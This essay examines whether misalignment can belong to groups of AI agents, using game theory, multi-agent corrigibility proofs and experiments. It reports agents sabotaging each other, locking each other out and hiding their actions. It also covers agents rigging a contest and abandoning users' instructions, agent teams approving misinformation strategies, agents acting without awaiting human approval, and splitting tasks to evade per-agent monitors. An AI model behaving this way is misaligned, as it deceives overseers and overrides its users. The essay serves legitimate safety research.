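# Can misalignment be a property of AI ecosystems rather than individual models?

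## What does it mean to call an AI ecosystem misaligned?

Researchers usually treat alignment as a property of a single artificial intelligence (AI) system. A system is aligned if it behaves as certain people want or intend, and misaligned otherwise. Some researchers argue that this definition leaves out harms that arise when many systems, companies and people act at once, if those harms can't be traced to a defect in any one system. They think an ecosystem of systems, companies and people can be misaligned even when each AI system in it is aligned. Others accept that such harms occur but think "misalignment" is the wrong name for them.

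Suppose a city council runs a hardship fund for tenants who have fallen behind on rent. Its staff read about 200 applications a month and answer within two weeks. Then residents start asking AI assistants for help, and each assistant does what its user asks by writing a truthful, well-argued application. Applying now takes five minutes instead of an evening, so 2,000 applications arrive each month. The wait grows to three months, and a tenant with a strong claim loses her flat before anyone reads her application. The assistants did not lie or disobey, and the residents and the council followed the rules. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that many institutions rely on the time and labour that acting on a large scale used to require, and that AI-written comments, applications and filings, which take little effort to produce, can overwhelm them.

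An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text or predictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI system" to mean one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal and may interact with other agents along the way. The developer trains or supplies the model, the deployer uses it in a product or a decision, and the user gives it instructions. An AI ecosystem consists of all of these, together with the rules and infrastructure through which they interact. In the hardship case, the council's application form and staffing are as much a part of the ecosystem as the assistants.

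### Aligned with what?

A system is always aligned *with* something, called its alignment target. Großmann takes a list of five possible targets from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Different targets can lead to different actions. An assistant aligned with a tenant's instructions writes the letter. One aligned with her interests might tell her that phoning a housing adviser would work faster, and one aligned with her values might ask whether she would mind going ahead of a neighbour in greater need.

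Whether a system is misaligned also depends on whose instructions or interests count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. It describes six ways this alignment can fail, including when an assistant favours its user or its developer at society's expense. By that standard, the assistants behind the council's flood of letters might already be misaligned, since each served a user while adding a little to everyone else's wait.

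Technical writers have often defined alignment more narrowly. The glossary of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defined it by the developer's values and intentions alone. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Usman Anwar and colleagues, did the same, but acknowledged that alignment in this sense does not directly concern a system's effects in the setting where people use it, or disagreements between developers and everyone else. It also acknowledged that alignment could even make a system more dangerous if the developer intends it to be dangerous.

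### Two definitions, and what each leaves out

The most carefully worked-out narrow definition comes from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how a developer might prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, by which they mean systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the routes to harm into four areas:

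- misuse, where a user deliberately gets the system to do harm against the developer's intent;
- misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent;
- mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will;
- structural risks, where harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems.

"Knowingly" has a technical sense here. A system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic* reasons that its designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, which means it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to state the reason; it is enough that researchers could find it in the system's internal activations. Extrinsic reasons lie in the system's surroundings. If a chatbot jokes about death with no indication that the user is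 at a funeral, the reason for the harm is extrinsic and the joke counts as a mistake.

Shah and colleagues accordingly treat the sources of misalignment as properties of the system itself, and say that examining the model is enough to assess it, at least for given inputs. Examining a tenant's assistant would not reveal the council's queue. Their definition of structural risk covers harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. A harm that would persist after any single system was fixed is therefore structural by definition, and "ecosystem-level misalignment" becomes nearly a contradiction in terms. They add in a footnote that they would class most failures of "multi-multi alignment", the problem of aligning many AI systems with many people at once, as structural risks.

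They group harms by what would prevent them, and they set structural risks aside because these tend to need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. This practical choice implies nothing about how common or serious the excluded harms are. The boundary also depends on how one counts systems. If all the council's applicants use the same assistant, changing that one model might have reduced the number of applications, so the harm no longer clearly counts as a structural risk, even though the assistant behaves exactly as before.

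The glossary of the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly. An AI is misaligned if it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with people's intentions, values or norms. Depending on the setting, those people may be the developers, the users, a particular community or the whole of society. An assistant that satisfies its developer and its user can therefore still be misaligned with society. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* adopts a similar distinction from engineering, between verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society.

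Bengio and colleagues' definition allows for the claim that an ecosystem can be misaligned, but does not make it. They broaden what an AI can be misaligned with, but the thing that is misaligned is still "an AI". To call an ecosystem misaligned, one must also extend the term from a single system to an arrangement of systems and people. Bengio and colleagues do not use their broader definition consistently, either. When they explain how misalignment arises, they describe a model that acquires goals in conflict with its developers' intentions, which is the narrow usage.

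### From structural risk to multi-agent failure

DeepMind's fourth category, structural risk, traces back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both labels pick out the last step in a chain of causes, either the system that malfunctioned or the person who abused it, and suggest a remedy aimed at one agent, such as a more careful engineer or a better-guarded tool. In many situations, the level of risk would stay about the same even if that agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, whose test for structural risk applies the same counterfactual.

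Two of their examples pull in different directions. The first is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent and still contested interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring on a war that few of them had sought. The trains ran as their builders intended. The second is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Here somebody did make a dangerous choice, and the structure explains why it was tempting. Only the railway case has the form that matters for the ecosystem claim, with every component working as it should. (The philosopher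 Iris Marion Young's theory of structural injustice, which concerns who must act when no one is at fault, starts from a similar observation about society.)

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about technologies that change the situations people face, but by 2025 AI systems were also acting on one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting failures by what the agents aim at and what the people around them want. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals end up with one result when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. The hardship fund is a conflict in this broad sense if some agreed limit on applications would have left every applicant better off.

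An experiment with driving conventions illustrates miscoordination. Researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Another model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. Copies without this training failed to coordinate in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, leaving no clear path for the ambulance. The result is partly built in, since the researchers taught the two models incompatible rules, and it doesn't show how often such clashes would happen on real roads. It does show that two agents can share a goal and each follow a good rule, but still fail to achieve the goal together.

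Hammond and colleagues conclude more generally that aligning each agent with the person it acts for will not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. They also limit their scope, leaving out any problem that would arise in essentially the same way with one system, including alignment as usually understood. This is roughly the reverse of the DeepMind paper, which studies alignment and sets structure aside. Neither research programme covers ecosystem-level misalignment, which is one reason its definition remains unsettled.

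### Three readings of the claim

People who call an ecosystem misaligned may mean at least three different things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

On the *joint-outcome reading*, an ecosystem is misaligned when systems that are each aligned produce a bad result together. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) states that an individual can match its specification perfectly and still take part in collective dynamics that produce harm, even without overt misuse. Großmann frames the same point as a failure of composition, in which alignment established for the parts does not carry over to the whole and has to be established again at each level. This reading requires only that the outcome fall short of some standard, not that the collective have aims.

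The *emergent-goal reading* is the bolder claim that the collective behaves as if it pursued a goal that nobody chose. Hammond and colleagues call this emergent agency, by which they mean goals or capabilities that appear when innocuous systems combine. Emergent capabilities are easier to demonstrate. For example, Großmann cites work in which individually safe answers reveal harmful information when put together. Emergent goals are harder to demonstrate because a bad result can keep recurring without being a goal, as traffic jams do. Better evidence would be the group reaching the same result by a new means after someone blocked the old one.

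On the *goal-conflict reading*, an ecosystem is misaligned to the extent that its members' goals clash. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, have turned this into a number, by adapting a model of controversy in human populations. They count people and AI systems alike as agents. Within one "problem area", such as buying groceries, misalignment is the probability that two agents picked at random hold incompatible goals. With weights for how much each agent cares about the area, the score for area p is

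M(p) = Σ cᵢⱼ √(wᵢ wⱼ) / (n(n − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of agents, and cᵢⱼ measures the conflict between the goals of agents i and j, from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). The weight wᵢ, also from 0 to 1, is how much agent i cares about the problem area. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so the score is the average weighted conflict across pairs. The overall score is the mean of these scores over all problem areas. If every weight is 1 and a large population divides evenly among k mutually exclusive goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k, which is one-half for two goals and two-thirds for three.

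Their worked case involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. In groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit and the recommender maximises the value of the basket. These goals are mostly compatible. In household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying and the retailer wants to clear stock, while the recommender still maximises the value of the basket. Late at night, it steers the customer to clearance holiday items that she doesn't need and later returns. The customer's weights are 0.8 for groceries and 0.6 for household goods, the retailer's are 0.9 and 0.7, and the recommender's are 1.0 for both.

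| Pair | Conflict, groceries | Weighted | Conflict, household | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.5 | 0.324 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.9 | 0.697 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.3 | 0.251 |
| Average (the score) | | 0.09 | | 0.42 |

The overall score is 0.26. The model is useful because it captures how the same three parties can be well aligned on groceries but badly aligned on holiday decorations, a difference that a single label for the recommender would hide. However, Kierans and colleagues chose the input values for illustration, and they acknowledge that the model is a snapshot that ignores differences in power between agents.

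It also measures conflict between goals rather than harm. In the second case, self-driving cars and pedestrians, the misalignment score stays low almost throughout, even with every goal in complete conflict, because both parties give most of the problem areas low weights. In the driving experiment, both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but they failed in 31 of 40 runs. The measure assigns zero conflict to a shared goal, so it would score them as perfectly aligned. Colluding sellers would get the same score if the population excluded their customers. But ordinary competition between two shops raises the score even where it benefits all their customers.

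### What would count as evidence

The discussion below mainly tests the joint-outcome reading. This reading covers miscoordination and collusion, which the goal-conflict measure can miss, and it does not require showing that a group of systems has a purpose.

Calling an AI ecosystem misaligned requires care in specifying the target it should be aligned with. Großmann distinguishes misalignment as departure from a stated target from misalignment as any harmful outcome, and argues that the looser sense cannot be tested, because almost any bad result can be called "unintended" after the fact. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of that year. If transformers later did great damage, it would count as misaligned decades afterwards under a test based purely on consequences.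 Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time, and Großmann wants the target for an AI system fixed in advance in the same way.

The joint-outcome reading needs two such targets, one for each system and one for the ecosystem. If each assistant's target is its user's instructions and the ecosystem's target is the welfare of all tenants, a gap between them is unsurprising, because nobody asked the assistants to look after the other tenants. The claim is stronger when the two targets are the same and the group still fails to meet them. The driving experiment is a small-scale example of this stronger case.

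For the hardship fund to serve as evidence, someone would have to write down beforehand what each assistant should do and what the fund should achieve. They would have to check that the assistants kept to their target both during the flood and in a test before it. They would also have to see what happens when the same assistants work under a different arrangement, for example with fewer applicants or with a council that sorts letters by urgency. If the harm occurs under one arrangement but not another while the assistants behave identically, the arrangement accounts for the difference. If the assistants were exaggerating their users' hardship, or if correcting one of them clears the queue, the case is ordinary misalignment.

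Published studies do not yet fully meet this standard. Großmann, who believes that aligned agents can form misaligned collectives, concedes that the group studies he cites use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Even if each agent passes a test beforehand, the question may remain open. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that pass safety tests individually adopt positions as a group that are opposed to the ones they hold alone. This could be described as aligned agents forming a misaligned society, or as a sign that agents which give up their positions under social pressure were never reliably aligned and that individual testing failed to reveal this.

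## Can systems that each serve their own user well still harm everyone together?

Systems that each serve their own user well can still harm everyone together, and proving it takes little more than arithmetic. One example is enough to prove Großmann's claim that alignment does not carry over from the parts to the whole. In that example, every agent must do the best it can for its own user, and every user must still end up worse off than necessary. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has the terms to describe such a case.

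A *game* consists of players, the actions each can take, and a numerical payoff for each player for every combination of actions. A player's *best response* is whichever action gives it the highest payoff, given the other players' actions. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which every player is making a best response, so none can gain by changing its action alone. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it may be bad for everyone. In the example below, the players are AI agents, and an agent's payoff is the benefit to its user.

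### A shared service

Suppose several agents use one online service that slows down as they use it more. Each request gives the user whose agent sent it a value of 30 minus the total number of requests from all agents. If only one agent uses the service, it does best by sending 15 requests. Each is then worth 15, for a total of 225, whereas 14 or 16 requests would give a total of 224.

If a second user also has an agent, and the two agents send 7 and 8 requests, the users still get 225 between them. But the agent sending 8 could do better for its user by sending 11, which would be worth 132 instead of 120. The other agent then has a reason to change its number too, and the adjustments stop only when each sends 10. Those 20 requests are worth 10 each, or 200 in total. With nine agents, each ends up sending 3, and the 27 requests are worth 3 each, or 81 in total. Each user gets 9, although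 an equal share of 225 would be 25.

The general result follows in a few steps. An agent that sends q requests while the others send S earns its user q × (30 − S − q). Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the agent's best response satisfies q = 30 − S − q. The right-hand side is the value of one request, which is the same for everybody, so all n agents must send the same number. The total is then nq, which gives q = 30 − nq, or

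q = 30/(n + 1)

Together the users get 900n/(n + 1)², which shrinks towards zero as agents join.

| Agents | Requests from each | Total requests | Value of one request | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 29 | 1 | 29 | 1 | 29 |

Each of these agents makes the best choice for its own user, given what the others send. When the other eight send 24 requests in total, sending 3 earns an agent's user 9, while sending 2 or 4 would earn 8. If one agent dropped to 2 anyway, its user would lose 1, but each of the other 24 requests would be worth 1 more, so the other eight users would gain 24 in total. The third request therefore gains 1 for its sender's user and loses 24 for everyone else. Economists call such a loss an *externality* because it falls on people who had no part in the decision, and an agent that faithfully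 serves one user doesn't take it into account.

Shared resources of this kind are common. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents that can use up a fixed daily pool of shared credits for calling an online program as each pursues its own task. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. People could already do this by phone, but the tedium discourages them.

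*Institutional AI* (2026) describes the general problem that some player can gain by departing from the outcome with the highest total payoff. If nine agents kept to 15 requests in all, each user would get 25, but any one agent could raise its own user's payoff to about 69 by sending 8⅓ requests instead of 1⅔ (averaged over many rounds). The best outcome is therefore unstable unless something holds the agents to it. The prospect of retaliation may do this if the same agents meet repeatedly, just as it can let sellers keep prices high without an agreement.

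### Changing the rules or changing the agents

One fix is to charge a fee for each request. With a fee of 13⅓, a request is worth 16⅔ minus the total number of requests after the fee is paid, so each of the nine agents sends 16⅔/10, or 1⅔. Together they send 15 requests, each worth 15 before the fee, which gives the full 225. The operator collects 200 of this in fees and returns it to the users. The agents still care only about their own users, but the new rule changes the result.

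The fee for each request equals the loss it causes the other users. When the total is 15, the other eight users account for 13⅓ requests, and one more request lowers the value of each of those by 1, so the fee is 13⅓. The operator can refund the proceeds without weakening the incentive by paying each user an eighth of what the other eight paid. If it split the proceeds nine ways instead, each agent could count on its user recovering a ninth of whatever that user paid, and would send slightly too many requests.

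The alternative is to keep the rules and replace the agents with ones that weigh every user's interests equally, so that each aims for the highest total value regardless of who receives it. If the agents were making 27 requests in total, any of them would cut back. Once the total reaches 15, none has a reason to change its number of requests, and the users together get a value of 225 without a fee.

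These public-spirited agents are easy to exploit. If one user switches back to an agent that serves only him, the other eight agents still try to maximize the total, regardless of who gets it, so they send fewer requests whenever his agent sends more. In the only equilibrium, his agent sends all 15 requests and he gets the whole 225, leaving nothing for the other eight users. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of the same pattern, in which agents that respect a shared resource lose out to agents that do not. If a developer sold public-spirited assistants, customers would probably prefer a rival's.

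Whether the nine original agents were aligned depends on the alignment target. If the target is the interest of an agent's own user, all nine met it perfectly and the harm came from the arrangement. If the target is the interest of everyone affected, each agent was misaligned, since it caused a loss of 24 for a gain of 1, and replacing the agents removes the problem. The example therefore proves that serving each user faithfully can make all of them worse off, but not the stronger claim that every agent can meet a target that the group fails to meet.

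Judging an ecosystem also depends on whose interests count. If the agents were sellers deciding how much to bring to market, the same arithmetic would describe ordinary competition. The sellers would earn less than if they all held back, and their customers would benefit from the lower prices.

### Is a shared target enough?

Making the agents' goals more alike helps less than one might expect. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which each person (the principal) hands all decisions to an agent, and the agents then interact. An agent is perfectly aligned if it ranks outcomes exactly as its principal does, and perfectly capable if it always makes a best response. The paper proves that a game between two perfectly aligned and capable agents, with two actions each, can have only one equilibrium, in which the principals lose almost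 everything they stood to gain.

Suppose two agents, each acting for a different principal, choose whether to hold back or grab. If both hold back, each principal gets 100, and if both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, its principal gets 101 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets its principal 1 more by grabbing. So if each agent does the best it can for its own principal, both grab, and each principal gets 1 instead of 100.

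Sourbut and colleagues also proved that nearly identical goals do not rule this out. The traveller's dilemma shows how. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both receive it. Otherwise, the agent that named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so both have nearly the same interest in high numbers. Yet if one names 100, the other does best with 99, to which the best reply is 98, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2. These proofs establish that such games exist, but not how often agents will meet one in practice. They also assume that agents follow the reasoning to the end, and agents that stopped earlier might do better.

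Agents with an identical goal can still face a *coordination* problem, in which several combinations of actions would work but the agents have to settle on the same one. For example, two agents on the shared service that both want the highest total value can reach 225 if either one sends 10 requests and the other sends 5. But if both send 10, each expecting the other to send 5, the total value is 200, the same as if each agent had served only its own user.

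This is what went wrong in the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, where the models trained on American and Indian rules usually blocked the ambulance. The researchers had GPT-4 write the training questions and answers about lane use and giving way, and checked them by hand. In each run, the ambulance came up from behind on a two-lane road, and the models each chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping their speed, without first agreeing on a side. A run failed if the two choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

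The researchers describe the set-up as simple and say it may not reflect real cars, which have complex sensors and continuous steering. The set-up also used GPT-3.5, a model long surpassed by 2026. But the underlying problem does not depend on weak models, because being good at following one country's rule does not tell a driver which rule the other driver is following.

Coordination failures are easier to repair than conflicts of interest. If agents share a goal and can communicate, one can announce its plan and the rest can adjust, since none has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues expect these failures to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except where communicating takes too much time or too many resources. They warn that conflicts of interest could get worse, because more capable agents are better at exploiting opportunities for selfish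 gain.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

Harmful interactions would matter less if people could reliably stop them. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people oversee it, modify it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of individually corrigible agents can fail to be corrigible as a whole, even when the agents and their overseer all receive the same payoff.

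They build on an earlier model of a single agent, the off-switch game, in which the agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The person knows how much the action is worth to them, but the agent is unsure. Waiting helps because the person will probably block a harmful action, but the person sometimes chooses wrongly, and more often when little is at stake. At the error level in the example below, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time, but an action worth 0.1 only 52 per cent of the time.

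In this model, an agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off. Suppose its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent defers when it is unsure of the action's value and thinks its overseer is reliable, and it stops deferring once it is confident enough. An agent in a group is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no agent, in any equilibrium, would do better by acting or switching off than by waiting.

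Their main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns. A different agent controls each campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one unless its agent launches it without asking. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and its payoff is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other to be worth −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit for deferring is 0.5, so either agent would defer if it were alone. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with the first agent's estimate listed first.

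| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, the first can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign. The second then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Neither then gains by changing, and this is the only equilibrium in which the agents do not randomise. Yet each expects less than if both had waited. They launch because an agent that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. It can prevent that by launching its own.

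Agrawal and colleagues prove that individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group in the additive case, where the value of the agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values. This holds whatever the agents believe and however many there are. The other agents' contribution is the same whether an agent acts, waits or switches off, so each agent faces the same decision as it did alone. When values do not add up this way, an agent faces a different decision and may fail the test that it passed alone. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that, for some beliefs and some ways of combining values, two agents are each individually corrigible but both waiting is not the only equilibrium.

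This explains the result in the advertising example. Once the second campaign is running, launching the first changes the firm's payoff by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. The first agent expects this change to be 0.384, but its uncertainty has also shrunk, and the limit for deferring is now only 0.16. With less at stake, the manager's choice is closer to random, so asking is worth less.

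Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" and report group failures under many other ways of combining values. The term fits the general guarantee better than it fits any particular pair of agents, because a small interaction breaks corrigibility only in agents that were already close to the limit above which they stop deferring. In one of their examples, that limit is 0.5, and acting together adds a bonus of 0.15 to the sum of the two values. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 then stops deferring, because 0.55 exceeds the limit, but an agent that expects 0.3 would still defer.

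The model also assumes that agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, answer to one overseer and know each other's beliefs. More importantly, these agents defer only when they calculate that deferring is better. If the manager never chose wrongly, waiting would never be worse than acting. An agent trained to wait as a fixed rule would still have waited in the advertising example. The theorem therefore applies to agents whose deference depends on their uncertainty, not to every way of keeping agents under control.

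In other cases, waiting is stable if all the agents do it, but they may not all end up waiting. An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both wait for human approval, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waited gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so each system's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Under the formal definition, the equilibrium in which both act is enough to make the group incorrigible, although a trusted line of communication might be all the two countries need to coordinate on waiting.

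*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) lists corrigibility among several safety properties that a group can lack even when all its members have them. Another is being easy to monitor, because someone can split a harmful task into pieces that look innocent to a monitor checking one agent at a time.

### When good behaviour does carry over

The simplest case in which a property of individual agents carries over to the whole system is when the agents' effects do not interact. If the two campaigns had separate budgets and different customers, their values would add up and each agent's willingness to wait would carry over. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems to come close to this condition. A property also carries over if each agent keeps it whatever the others do, as with the fixed rule of waiting, but an agent that follows such a rule waits even when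 waiting does harm.

Where agents' effects interact, the agents must be able to cooperate as well as be aligned. Sourbut and colleagues measure this *collective capability* by how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible total the agents close. They show that if all agents are perfectly aligned with their users and perfectly capable, both individually and collectively, then no user could do better without another doing worse. The total for users may still fall short of the maximum, because an agent that treats its user's mild preference as a desperate need will pull the outcome towards that user. To guarantee the highest total, all the agents must also represent the strength of their users' preferences on a common scale.

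The result is partly true by definition, since collective capability measures the welfare the agents achieve. It still helps locate a failure. The nine agents on the shared service score perfectly on individual alignment and individual capability, and zero on collective capability. To raise that last score, someone has to give them a way to communicate, make binding commitments or enforce shared rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points to older research which found that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated breaches.

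These arrangements may also have to withstand small errors. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, for any level of error, however slight, there is a game in which perfect play gives every player its best outcome but play with errors of that size can leave everyone close to the worst. Many games are less sensitive to error, and the paper gives a limit on the loss for those in which slightly imperfect play stays close to an equilibrium. But in the sensitive games, each agent loses only a small fraction of what it could have gained given the others' actions, so its error would look negligible if agents were tested one at a time.

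## What happens when well-trained agents are put together in experiments?

The theorems show that agents that behave well alone can fail together, but they don't show whether real AI models do. Testing this requires running the same model on the same task both alone and in a group. Few experiments make this comparison cleanly, and some of the agents tested were less reliable alone than "well-trained" suggests.

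### One model, alone and in an organisation

The most direct comparison is in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organisations", which are teams of agents with different roles that exchange messages and work towards a common goal. Each team used the same model as the single agent. The main results are for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the AI company where most of the researchers work.

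In ten of the tasks, a client asks a consultancy for a business plan. The researchers based each task on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In one, the client is a regional bank that wants more customers and higher profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had allegedly pursued these goals through discriminatory lending. The agents in the consultancy are managers, specialists and interns who email one another, and one writes the final proposal.

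In the other two tasks, a team of agents writes software. One program recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tend to attract more views. The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers designed these tasks so that no program could fully meet both the business goal and the ethical one.

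Another language model scored the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 on both business value and ethics. The ethics score measures how closely a proposal follows the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, so the alignment target is the developer's own specification. The software tasks needed no judge, and their ethics score falls as the program recommends more false articles or misses more cases of sepsis.

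On the consultancy tasks, organisations scored higher than single agents for business value but 2.92 points lower for ethics. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points (1.59 standard deviations), which is very large by the usual conventions. For example, when the client wanted to sell more painkillers, single agents averaged 5.16 for ethics and organisations averaged 3.42.

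An automatic judge might reward cautious wording. To check, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out, without knowing which kind of system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave organisations an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The automatic judge had given 0.42 and 0.85, so it overstated the gap somewhat, but the human raters found a gap in the same direction. The raters were crowdworkers, so the comparison shows that the judge broadly agrees with lay opinion but doesn't test whether it agrees with experts in ethics or law.

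The gap depends heavily on the model. When the researchers repeated the tasks with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows how much lower organisations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |
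| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and organisations by the same amount, 0.21, so the gap between them did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics even as a single agent, and teams of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly. Because the constitution was not written for OpenAI's models, Shen and colleagues also scored them against OpenAI's published specification, and again found differences in only some scenarios.

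The transcripts suggest why the Claude teams did worse. A manager splits the job into pieces, and an agent that only makes financial projections or searches the web sees little of how the plan would affect people. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the strategy. The gap stayed much the same across 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various chains of command.

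Opus 4.1 mostly kept to its specification when working alone. When the researchers told agents to ignore ethics, single agents on the news task did about as badly as organisations, which suggests that the model's aversion to spreading misinformation was shallow. When a consultancy produces a harmful plan, the agent that writes the plan is itself breaking the specification. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep to its specification alone and depart from it in a team, but not that a team can fail while every member keeps to the specification.

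### Incompatible instructions

Shen's teams shared a goal, whereas Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which the agents' goals could not all be met. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At the start, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models. The company had seen similar behaviour in real use.

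With every model, the agents soon interpreted one another's changes as deliberate interference. They began to sabotage the others' work, lock one another out of the server and disguise what they were doing. The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop.

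With Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or had not ended after four hours. But more capable models did not always make peace sooner. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and later gave back what it had taken.

In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the misunderstanding and asked for a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best. The agent programming in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, so the agents could end the damage without asking any of the users what they wanted.

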